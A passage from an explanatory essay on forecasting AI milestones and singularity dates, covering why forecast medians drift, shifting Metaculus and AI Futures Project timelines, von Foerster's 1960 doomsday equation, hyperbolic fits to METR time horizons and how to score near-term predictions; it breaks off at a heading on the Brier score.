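The forecast date recedes in all three columns, but the remaining wait grows only in the last, which shows the Pareto curve. There, the date moves two years later for every year that passes.

Forecasts of AI milestones usually have a long tail of late dates. The AI Futures Project has said that another year of data should, on average, make its forecasts more certain. But if a milestone came to look further off, the forecasters might become less certain, because their uncertainty would spread over more years. They also expect computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly in later years, which makes the tail longer.

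### Why the move should not be predictable

A forecaster who expects, on average, to name a later date next year should name that later date now. A consistent forecaster's expected date therefore cannot drift in a direction they can foresee. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

An expected date can be likely to recede and still stay the same on average. If an event has a constant 10% chance of happening each year, its expected date is year 10. There is a 10% chance that it happens in year 1 and a 90% chance that it doesn't, in which case the expected date becomes year 11. The average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10, the same as before.

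Forecasters keep publishing new dates for an event only until it happens. Out of 1,000 milestones that each have a 10% chance of happening in any given year, about 100 would happen in the first year and drop off the list. The forecast dates for the other 900 would all move later. Someone who looked only at those 900 would conclude that the forecasters were too optimistic, even though every forecast was correct.

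The martingale rule applies to expected dates, but most published AI forecasts are medians, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. If the event has a 10% chance of happening each year, the median is in year 7. After one year, there is a 10% chance that the event happened in year 1 and a 90% chance that it didn't, which moves the median to year 8. The probability-weighted average of these dates is year 7.3, later than the original median. A median can therefore drift later predictably even if the forecaster makes no error.

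The probability that the event comes before a fixed date does not drift in this way. In this example, the chance of an event by the end of year 7 is 52%. A year later, it is 100% if the event has happened and 47% if it hasn't, and the average weighted by the chance of each outcome is still 52%. Publishing such probabilities makes it much easier to see whether forecasters have changed their minds.

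### Randomly timed improvements

In the random version of the growth model by Li and colleagues, forecast dates recede even though growth is accelerating. Improvements to AI software arrive one at a time and tend to come sooner as the software gets better. In the version closest to the earlier 19-month example, every improvement doubles the software's quality, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months on average.

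Until a doubling happens, it has the same chance of happening each day, so the expected wait for it stays the same however long people have already waited. The expected time to the singularity therefore stays at 19.0 months until the first doubling, and the forecast date moves one day later each day. When the doubling happens, the expected time left drops at once to 14.5 months, and the forecast date moves 4.5 months earlier.

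| Time the first doubling takes | Forecast date just before it | Forecast date just after it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | month 21.0 | month 16.5 |
| 4.5 months | month 23.5 | month 19.0 |
| 8 months | month 27.0 | month 22.5 |

The drift and the jump cancel out on average, as the martingale rule requires. The date ends up later than month 19 if the first doubling takes more than 4.5 months, which has a 37% chance. But anyone who checks the forecast between two improvements will see the date moving later, even if the singularity ends up coming unusually early.

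As the singularity gets closer, the uncertainty about its date shrinks in months but stays just as large relative to the time left. The expected time left is always 4.22 times the current average doubling time, and there is a 90% chance that the true time left is between 2.1 and 7.1 doubling times. That range is 9.7 to 31.9 months at the start and 2.1 to 7.1 months once doublings take one month on average, but the upper end is still 3.3 times the lower end. Li and colleagues show that, within the model, no forecasting method can bring the typical error below 37% of the expected time left.

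This result assumes that the forecaster knows the growth exponent ε, the size of each improvement and the rate at which improvements currently arrive. Real forecasters do not know these things, so they would start out less certain than the forecaster in the model and could become more certain as they learned.

The size of an improvement matters a great deal, but Li and colleagues note that nothing in the data corresponds to it directly. The next table gives their results for four sizes, all starting from the same average growth rate.

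| Each improvement multiplies quality by | Expected months to the singularity | 90% range in months | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | almost none |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

If progress consists of 1% improvements, the first arrives after about two days on average, so the forecast date never drifts far before the next one. If progress depends on rare tenfold breakthroughs, the forecast date could slip for a year or more even if the forecast is sound. Improvements of varying size make the date even harder to predict than equal-sized improvements with the same expected date.

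### An infinite expected wait for a certain event

Li and colleagues also consider a forecaster who doesn't know ε. The remaining time is 1/(ε·g), so the forecast depends heavily on ε. With their starting growth rate g of 15.4% a month, the singularity comes after 6.5/ε months. That is 16.65 months if ε is 0.39, 54 years if it is 0.01, and 541 years if it is 0.001.

Suppose a forecaster considers every value of ε between 0 and 1 equally likely. The wait is longer than t months if ε is smaller than 6.5/t, which has probability 6.5/t. The median wait is 13 months, but the forecaster has an 11% chance of waiting more than five years and a 0.5% chance of waiting more than a century.

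However, the average wait is infinite. Waits between 10 and 100 months add about 15 months to the average. Waits between 100 and 1,000 months are ten times as long but a tenth as likely, so they also add about 15 months. Each further tenfold range adds the same amount, and there are infinitely many of them. A singularity is still certain to happen, because every value of ε above zero gives it a finite date.

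Li and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever the forecaster's probability density for ε is continuous and above zero at ε = 0, even if a very small ε is unlikely. The cause is uncertainty about ε rather than the randomness of the improvements, since the expected wait is finite when ε is known.

For a less artificial example, they used a published range for λ/β, the ratio that determines whether ε is positive. The range has a 90% interval of 0.73 to 2.09 and gives a 74% chance that a singularity happens at all. If it does, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7.4% chance of more than ten. They say these figures illustrate the calculation but do not validate the range it starts from.

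This is the most extreme way for a forecast to recede. In the example with equally likely values of ε, a forecaster who knew only that the singularity had not yet come would give a median of five more years after waiting five years, and ten more after waiting ten, even though the date of the singularity had not changed. A real forecaster would also have growth data from those years, which would help to estimate ε, so the forecast date need not recede this quickly. The median and the chance of a wait under two years are both finite, and they are far more informative than the expected date.

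### How AI forecast dates have moved

The forecasting website Metaculus combines its users' predictions of when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. The combined date has moved both earlier and later since early 2025.

| Date of reading | Forecast date | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | 32 months |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 months |
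| October 2026 | September 2027 | 11 months |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the forecast wait grew from 20 months to 25. If the event had the same chance of happening every month, the wait would have stayed at 20 months, so the date slipped five months further than that model predicts. Three months later, Metaculus showed a date almost a year earlier. Time passing without the event can't move the forecast date earlier, so the users must have changed their view of AI progress or of the question, or different users must have taken part.

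These movements are small compared with the earlier ones. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a forecast of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the community's prediction in early 2020. January 2026 has passed with the question still open, so that forecast was too early, but the community's current date is much closer to it than to the 2020 prediction. The date in AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers has also moved earlier, from 2047 to 2042.

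The AI Futures Project has moved its dates more often. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline of *AI 2027* was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. The group's new model then put full automation of coding several years later. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. An AI system counts as an automated coder if a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

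Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought these dates forward to mid-2028 and mid-2030. The forecasters now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one. At four months per doubling, this lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

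The dates moved slightly earlier again in August 2026, and much earlier in the newest update, from November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless AI companies or governments deliberately slow development. This means an AI that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up. Before this update, Kokotajlo expected such a system soonest of anyone in the group, and he gave a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

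The main reason was a METR investigation at Anthropic. According to Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), METR found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, the chance of reaching that figure by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

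The martingale rule allows a surprise like this if forecasters could not have predicted it. Zvi thinks they could have. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he describes many of the November updates as people making updates they should have made earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been reporting such acceleration. Six weeks before, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. His criticism is fair for anyone who ignored the companies' figures. But companies may overstate their progress, so independent confirmation was also news to forecasters who had discounted those figures. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are now overreacting.

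The date could also recede again. The writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that both METR's measurements and the AI Futures Project's forecasts overstate what AI can do in real research. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that, between June and October, the length of task its systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, which have clear criteria for success. If the messy parts of research limit automation, Naam's measure would be the better guide to when research is automated.

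### Finding out why a date moved

A forecast date can move later because the event hasn't happened yet, because progress was slower than the forecaster expected, or because the forecaster is now predicting a different event. It is best to rule out the last possibility first, because comparing dates for different events is meaningless.

In January 2026, the Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the Guardian and other newspapers had compared its old most likely date with a new median. These dates can differ even within a single forecast. If an event has a constant 10% chance of happening each year until it occurs, the most likely single year is the first, while the median is in the seventh. Comparing the two would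 suggest a six-year delay even if nobody had changed their mind. The newspapers had also attributed the default dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo, when they came from Lifland's settings. The dates really had moved later, but part of the reported delay was not a change of view.

The conditions attached to a forecast can also change. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for government action and other deliberate slowdowns, and its authors had made different assumptions. It then decided to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, which gives an earlier date than allowing for slowdowns. Between August and November, it also changed its main milestone from the automated coder to the superhuman researcher. Research includes more than coding, so the change from 2028 to 2027 understates how much earlier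 the forecast became.

Fixed wording helps, but somebody still has to interpret it. Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* leaves disputed cases to a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. The official date is the day someone first described the qualifying system in public, even if the judges recognise it only later. This might explain why, in the October 2026 reading on weakly general AI, the range around the forecast date began in September 2026, a month before the reading. Some users may think that a system already announced will eventually qualify, while others may not have updated their predictions.

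If two forecasts concern the same event under the same condition, one can calculate how far the median date should have moved just because time passed without the event happening. This requires the whole older forecast, not just its median. One removes the probability assigned to dates that have passed, scales up the rest to total 100%, and finds the new median.

In February 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gave a 25% chance by December 2025, a 50% chance by October 2027 and a 75% chance by March 2032. Interpolating between these dates puts roughly a third of the probability before July 2026. Removing that third, since those dates had passed, moves the median to 2030. The actual forecast in July 2026 was August 2028, which was ten months later than the February 2025 forecast but well over a year earlier than the passage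 of time alone would have made it. Forecasters had apparently seen progress that made them more optimistic, even though their forecast date had moved later. The calculation is rough, since the question had several hundred more forecasters by 2026, but the gap is too large for the interpolation to explain.

Checking whether progress has been slower than expected requires a prediction about something that can be measured before the milestone arrives. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have produced a time horizon of eight hours by August. This did not happen, but the time horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer run. A forecaster who had given the very fast scenario some weight would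 therefore have a reason to move the date later, even though progress had sped up.

Forecast dates can also move earlier, as Cotra (2026) describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, when the best measured time horizon was about five hours, she predicted about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours, and she already thought her forecast was much too low. The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it could justify an earlier date but not a precise one.

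A date can also move because the forecaster corrects an error or changes an input. For example, Lifland's median moved by more than two years after critics found mistakes in the *AI 2027* model. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple calculation that shows how much one input can matter. It is based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2 and thought that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The model assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so it has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. With his estimate of five months per doubling, the automated coder arrives after 21 months, in May 2028.

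Kokotajlo had chosen five months partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower than the surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested. Those surveys, corrected for an unusually strong model, gave about 3.5 months, which puts the date at November 2027. If he had started from 3.5 months and then accepted his colleagues' view, his forecast would have receded by half a year on the same day, without any change in AI.

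## Singularity dates fitted to data, and what became of them

Unlike a forecaster's estimate, a date calculated from a growth curve changes only when someone fits the curve again. The best-known date of this kind, Friday 13 November 2026, came from a 1960 study of world population. When it passed, about 8.3 billion people were alive. Later attempts used newer population figures, AI time horizons and a count of research papers. Like the 1960 study, they show how little we can learn from early data about an end date.

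### Friday, 13 November 2026

In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, gave a date on which human population would "approach infinity" if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, explains that the authors collected 24 estimates of world population for dates between the years 0 and 1958 and fitted them with

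dN/dt = a·N^(1+k)

N is the population, a is a constant, and k is the same growth exponent as ε. The best fit had k close to 1, so the curve was a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date.

Von Foerster and his colleagues attributed the accelerating growth to cooperation. *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model* (Zaccone and Trachenko, 2025) describes them as treating humanity as a single player in a game against nature. A larger population could produce more and protect itself better, so its growth rate would rise with its size.

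With ε = 1, the population is C/(t* − t), where C is about 180 billion if time is in years. The time left is then 1/g, where g is the current growth rate, so that rate is enough to calculate the date. The astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner made this calculation for 1972, when the population was 3.73 billion. His growth constant implied growth of 1.87% a year, which left 54 years and again gave 2026.

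The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper gave its date an error of plus or minus five and a half years. But the paper also warned that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death", and some readers took the prediction seriously. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* introduced von Foerster as the latest person to predict human extinction, though with "earnest and scholarly equations". The idea also appeared in the comic strip Pogo, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

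*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) calls the paper tongue-in-cheek. Rocha had discussed it with von Foerster, who expected social, biological or ecological limits to act as a "people-stat", controlling population as a thermostat controls temperature. Von Foerster wanted to show that past trends cannot predict a system that regulates itself, and to persuade people to act on population growth before scarcity limited it. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1962 follow-up by the same three authors, whose title contrasts "projections" with "forecasts". The original paper's subtitle describes a projection, because it contains an "if".

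### When population left the curve

The table compares the 1960 curve, with ε rounded to 1, with population figures from the time and since.

| Date | Population on the curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.7 billion | about 3 billion |
| 1972 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 2023 | 53 billion | 8.1 billion |
| 13 October 2026 | about 2,100 billion | about 8.3 billion |

For more than thirty years, the real population was larger than the curve predicted. Umpleby's 1987 paper was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms reports that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy around 1993. These accounts roughly agree, because the population fell below the curve in the mid-1990s.

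The acceleration had ended much earlier. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) cites Cohen's view that population growth was fastest in the early 1960s, only a few years after the paper. Zaccone and Trachenko date the change to a slower kind of growth to around 1970. The slowdown took decades to show in the total population, partly because the total had started above the curve. In 1990 the total still seemed to fit the model well, but the growth rate had stopped following it long before. By 1993, the curve required growth of about 3% a year, which the world has never reached.

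In the model, the growth rate could rise with population indefinitely. Cohen says that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) adds that growth had accelerated earlier because medicine, sanitation and food production let more children survive, and that families had fewer children as survival improved. Falling death rates can raise growth only so far. A population with four births a year per hundred people would grow by 4% a year even if nobody died, and the curve required faster growth than that from about 2002.

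Even allowing for its error of five and a half years, the prediction fails. If C stayed the same and the singularity came in 2032, there would already be more than 30 billion people. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) puts the actual number at around 8.3 billion and notes that many countries now worry about falling birth rates instead. Repeating von Hoerner's calculation with the recent growth rate of a little under 1% a year would leave more than a century, compared with 54 years in 1972. The calculated time left has about doubled over more than fifty years, which could not have happened if growth had continued to follow the original equation.

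### A peak instead of a singularity

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the fit with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N, which falls to zero in a straight line if N follows a hyperbola with ε = 1. From about 1800 to 2000, the data lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030. After 2000, the data bend upwards, away from zero.

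To describe the bend, Yakovenko replaced the straight line with

1/N = √((2030 − t)² + 32²)/C

Here C is 263 billion. Long before 2030, the 32 has little effect, so the formula is nearly the old hyperbola. Close to 2030, the 32 keeps 1/N above zero, so the population peaks at about 8.2 billion in that year and then declines.

The bend is clear in the data, but the date of the peak is much less certain, and 2030 looks too early. Yakovenko's formula puts the peak in the same year as the singularity it replaces, though nothing about births or deaths requires the two to coincide. He used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the United Nations' figures, but the population, at 8.3 billion, is already above his maximum. His formula also implies that growth should have fallen to about 0.3% a year by now, well below the recent rate. According to Origo, the United Nations projects a peak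 of 10.3 billion in 2084.

Yakovenko reports that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, in a 2001 paper, tried later singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on population data up to 2000. Fitting the formula N = C/(t* − t)^q gave powers q of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. Yakovenko considers these differences too small to establish anything other than a simple hyperbola. But a change of only 0.13 in the power moves the date by ten years.

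David Roodman's 2020 model of world economic output over twelve thousand years allowed for random shocks and gave a median singularity date of 2047. The economist William Nordhaus instead tested whether the economy showed the changes that should come before a singularity, such as faster productivity growth, and concluded that one was not near. Unlike curve fitting, his approach can show that the supposed cause of the acceleration is missing even when the curve fits the data.

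### The dispute over METR's time horizons

In 2025, soon after METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, the LessWrong user Valentin2026 fitted a hyperbola to METR's data. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* assumed that the time horizon H follows

H = K/(t* − t)^q

where K is a constant. The power q equals 1/ε, so a larger q means that growth depends less strongly on the level already reached. The post calculated a date for each of five powers, along with the time between a one-month time horizon and an infinite one.

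| Power q | Growth exponent ε | Fitted singularity | Time from a one-month horizon to an infinite one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 November 2025 | 1 day |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 May 2026 | 1 month |
| 3 | 0.33 | 15 November 2026 | 4 months |
| 4 | 0.25 | 29 May 2027 | 7 months |
| 5 | 0.2 | 11 December 2027 | 12 months |

The third date is two days after von Foerster's, a coincidence the author found funny. An infinite time horizon would mean that AI could do any task a professional software engineer can do, though perhaps not research that produces a breakthrough only once every few years. The post did not claim that this would be a technological singularity.

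Higher powers fitted the data better, but the author did not want to go above 3, partly because comparable powers in physics are usually close to 1. The other reason was an idea the author attributed to Nikola Jurkovic, that an AI able to do month-long tasks could do any cognitive task, so a one-month horizon should come only a few months before an infinite one. A commenter below the post, apparently Jurkovic, said he had not meant to suggest this.

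If q rises and t* moves later in proportion, the hyperbola gets closer to an exponential. The improvement in fit at higher powers may therefore mean that the data are exponential.

According to the post, even the hyperbola with q = 1 had only a third of the exponential's mean squared error. Another user, gjm, checked the code and found that the comparison was unfair. The author had fitted the hyperbolas to the time horizons themselves, but the exponential to their logarithms. A fit to logarithms minimises percentage errors, so missing a two-minute horizon by one minute matters as much as missing a two-hour horizon by one hour. The author had then scored both kinds of curve by their errors in hours, which depend mostly on the last few, largest values and which only the hyperbolas had been fitted to minimise.

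By that standard, the original exponential had a total error of 1.29, compared with 0.209 for the hyperbola with q = 2. When gjm also fitted the exponential directly to the time horizons, its error fell to 0.107, about half the hyperbola's. An earlier comment by gjm put the hyperbola's error at 0.141, still higher than the exponential's. Fitting both curves to logarithms raised the hyperbola's error to about 6.9.

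The author checked the code, agreed, and added a correction at the top of the post, writing that the reasons for looking for a hyperbola still stand but that there is "so far no experimental confirmation". The author also noted that the fit should have accounted for METR's uncertainty about each measurement. METR's own comparison, mentioned earlier, also favoured an exponential over a hyperbola.

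Three of the five dates have passed. The first was clearly wrong, since the best measured time horizon was only about five hours in January 2026. By the second date, the leading models were reaching the 16-hour limit of METR's tasks, so METR could not have distinguished a very long horizon from an infinite one. The internal OpenAI data that Naam cites do show a finite task length after that date. But the missed dates don't rule out hyperbolic growth in general, because a hyperbola with a higher power can always have a later date.

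### A Tuesday in 2034

The blogger Cam Pedersen made the weakness of such fits into a joke. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a post from early 2026, calculates a singularity in 2034 to the millisecond and displays a countdown. Pedersen used five series:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models
- the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a dollar buys
- the time between major model releases
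- the share of code written by GitHub's Copilot
- the number of papers about "emergent" AI behaviour over the previous twelve months

Each series had its own hyperbola, but all five had to share one end date, the singularity. When Pedersen looked for the date with the smallest total error, the answer was always the latest date the search allowed. A hyperbola with a very distant end date is almost a straight line over a few years, and straight lines fitted most of the series well.

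Pedersen then checked each series for a finite end date at which a hyperbola fitted better than at earlier or later dates. Only the count of papers had one, so the 2034 date comes entirely from that series. Without it, the date returns to the edge of the search range, while removing any other series does not change it. Copilot had only two data points, which a hyperbola with two adjustable numbers always fits perfectly. A reader later found three wrong MMLU scores, and Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond.

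The precision and the countdown are satire. Pedersen calls the exercise "unhinged" and says the simplicity of the method should worry readers. Pedersen seems more serious in arguing that people's attention to AI is accelerating while the machines improve steadily, and that this attention is already disrupting jobs, politics and public trust.

The five series cannot support the claim about the machines. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so they could not follow a hyperbola to infinity however capable AI became. Pedersen took the logarithm of the tokens per dollar, so a straight line in that series means exponential improvement. The count of papers about emergence, used as a measure of attention, could have grown partly because AI research as a whole grew. If someone tests several series and keeps the only one that curves, the curve may be due to chance.

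### Why early data cannot fix the date

On a hyperbola, the current growth rate is q divided by the time left. Growth of 10% a year therefore fits q = 1 with ten years left, q = 2 with twenty years left, or an exponential with no end date. Telling them apart requires measuring how the growth rate changes, and at first it changes very little. The table shows how far each curve rises from the same starting level.

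| Years later | q = 1, singularity in year 10 | q = 2, singularity in year 20 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 1.38 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.78 | 1.65 |
| 8 | 5.00 | 2.78 | 2.23 |
| 9 | 10.0 | 3.31 | 2.46 |

The two hyperbolas differ by only about 3% after three years, although one reaches its singularity ten years before the other. After five years, halfway to the earlier singularity, they still differ by only about 12%. The uncertainty in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was far larger than that, so a single measurement of this kind could not detect such differences. The curves separate clearly only when the earlier singularity is close.

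More complicated curves make the problem worse. In the same dispute, gjm fitted a double exponential to METR's data that looked almost identical to the ordinary exponential but predicted much faster growth later. An S-shaped curve fitted the data even better, partly because it had more adjustable numbers, and predicted much slower growth. Choosing between these forecasts requires knowing what drives the growth, not just how well each curve fits.

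Even a good fit over a long period can fail if the cause of the growth changes. Yakovenko found that population before 1700 followed a slower accelerating curve, with a singularity in the year 3130. Around 1700, growth became much faster, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and the date moved to 2030. An analyst with perfect records in 1650 would therefore have predicted a singularity more than a thousand years later than the new curve did, and growth did not follow the new curve to its end either. Similarly, when Zaccone and Trachenko's growth equation is fitted to 1929 to 1978 and continued, it gives a singularity around 2053, but their fit for the years since 1970 has none.

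### How long it takes to detect acceleration

Finding out whether growth is accelerating is easier than finding its end date. In their model of randomly timed improvements, Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer must see to tell whether growth is accelerating. To make the task as easy as they can, they assume that the observer sees every improvement as it happens, knows the initial rate of improvements, and knows exactly how much faster they would arrive after each one if growth were accelerating. After a set number of improvements, the observer decides once between steady exponential growth and accelerating growth, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

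For small values of ℓ, the number of improvements needed is approximately

n = (12·z²)^(1/3)·ℓ^(−2/3)

Here z is 1.645 for a 5% chance of error. The quantity ℓ measures how much each improvement speeds up the arrival of the next, and equals ε·ln(1 + h) if each improvement raises quality by a fraction h. After k improvements the logarithm of the arrival rate has risen by k·ℓ, so the total evidence grows roughly as ℓ²·n³, which is where the power of −2/3 comes from.

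For doublings, h is 1. With ε = 0.39, ℓ is 0.39 × 0.693, or 0.270. The two factors in the formula are then 3.19 and 2.39, which multiply to about 7.6 doublings. The share of the expected wait left after n doublings is e^(−ℓ·n), or about 13% here.

The formula is only approximate for improvements this large. The exact calculation by Li and colleagues gives nine doublings, because the chance of error after eight is still 6.4%. On average, the ninth doubling comes after 17.3 months, which leaves 1.7 months, or 8.8% of the expected wait. The exact results for other sizes of improvement are as follows.

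| Each improvement multiplies quality by | Improvements needed | Expected months before the decision | Expected months left afterwards | 90% range of months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 9.4 to 10.8 |
| 1.1 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 4.4 to 6.9 |
| 2 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

If progress came in many small improvements, an observer could detect the acceleration while more than half the expected wait for the singularity remained, rather than almost at the end, as would happen with a few large ones. Measures that capture small improvements would therefore give earlier warning than major model releases.

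A real observer who did not know the starting rate would probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, although Li and colleagues have not proved this. That would be about fourteen doublings in the example, leaving around two weeks. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of improvements would be enough to detect it reliably. But a real observer could get an earlier warning by using information that is not in the model, such as how much research AI systems are doing or how long each new system takes to build.

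Detecting acceleration also doesn't show that it will continue. In Yakovenko's analysis, population followed the fast hyperbola from about 1700 to 2000, roughly nine tenths of the time from the start of that curve to its singularity in 2030, and then diverged from the curve.

### Whether AI progress is hyperbolic now

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that its time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time measured over short periods falls to zero in a nearly straight line. A line through only these two figures would reach zero in early 2027, if each figure applies to the middle of its period.

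That date has little value, because a line through any two falling figures reaches zero somewhere. It also depends heavily on the second figure. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate doubles every 4.2 months. Using that figure instead of 89 days puts the date in late 2029. The two periods also overlap. In March 2026, METR corrected an error that had made recent time horizons up to 20% too long.

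METR's figures support a speed-up since 2024. The growth could be hyperbolic, double exponential, or exponential with a single change to a faster rate. To tell which, METR would need to see whether the doubling time keeps falling, but its measurements become unreliable for task lengths above 16 hours, where the three curves would begin to differ.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year from April 2024 to December 2025, about 90% faster than before. An Epoch analysis from September 2026 gives about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between the releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. The best score therefore began rising faster in 2024, but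 its pace has been roughly steady since.

This looks more like one change of pace than continuous acceleration. If the index is roughly the logarithm of some underlying ability, hyperbolic growth in that ability would make the index climb faster every year. If the yearly gain rose from 15 points to 16 over one year, the singularity would be about fifteen years away, but if it fell from 15 to 14, the calculation would give no date. Estimates of the yearly gain from different periods vary by about that much, so the index can neither establish nor rule out a distant singularity. It does count against a singularity within a year or two, because the yearly gains should then be rising sharply.

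METR's investigation at Anthropic suggests that progress has sped up again. This is some evidence for continuing acceleration, but the plausible range runs from a modest change to a dramatic one. A second speed-up could be part of hyperbolic growth or another single step, like the change in population growth around 1700. Several more estimates of the growth rate, made at regular intervals with the same method and with tasks long enough for the newest models, would help show which.

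## How to judge a near-term deadline for an AI milestone

Most people who wonder how much time is left hear predictions that AI will do a certain thing by next year, and never fit a growth curve themselves. Such a prediction can be checked within months, but only if someone defines success beforehand.

### Turning a remark into a forecast

In spring 2025, METR's chart of time horizons led people on social media to claim that within 12 months AI would "do a reasonable job on most >1hr messiest cognitive tasks". Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, cites this claim as an example of reading too much into the chart. The twelve months ended in spring 2026, but people can still argue whether the claim came true, because "reasonable job", "most" and "messiest" have no agreed meaning.

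Anyone who wants to check such a claim has to fix five things in advance:

1. **The event.** "AI writes 90% of code" could refer to one company or to the whole world, and to code that AI drafts or code that engineers accept.
2. **The measure.** Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard rules. A forecast of "90% by the end of 2026" is right by one score and wrong by the other.
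3. **Who measures.** A company that grades its own deadline has an interest in the result, and an outside evaluator may need the company's permission to look or to publish.
4. **The date.** It should be clear whether a model must exist by then or whether someone must have published its result. METR typically needs at least one or two weeks to run an evaluation, and sometimes publishes much later.
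5. **The probability.** Without a number, nobody can score the forecast.

Speakers most often leave out the last item, a numerical probability. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a catastrophe within six months. He meant a disaster that kills very large numbers of people, or the overthrow of the government. If neither happens by the deadline, about May 2027, someone who meant 5% and someone who meant 60% could both say the warning was reasonable, although the second would have been much further off. The warning may still be worth acting on, since even a 5% chance of such a disaster would justify a great deal of preparation.

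It helps to record a prediction's exact words on the day it is made, along with the question the speaker was answering. One can then estimate the chance of meeting the deadline from a measured trend and adjust it for how often similar deadlines have been met. When the date comes, one grades the prediction as recorded and ignores later explanations of what the speaker meant.

### The Brier score

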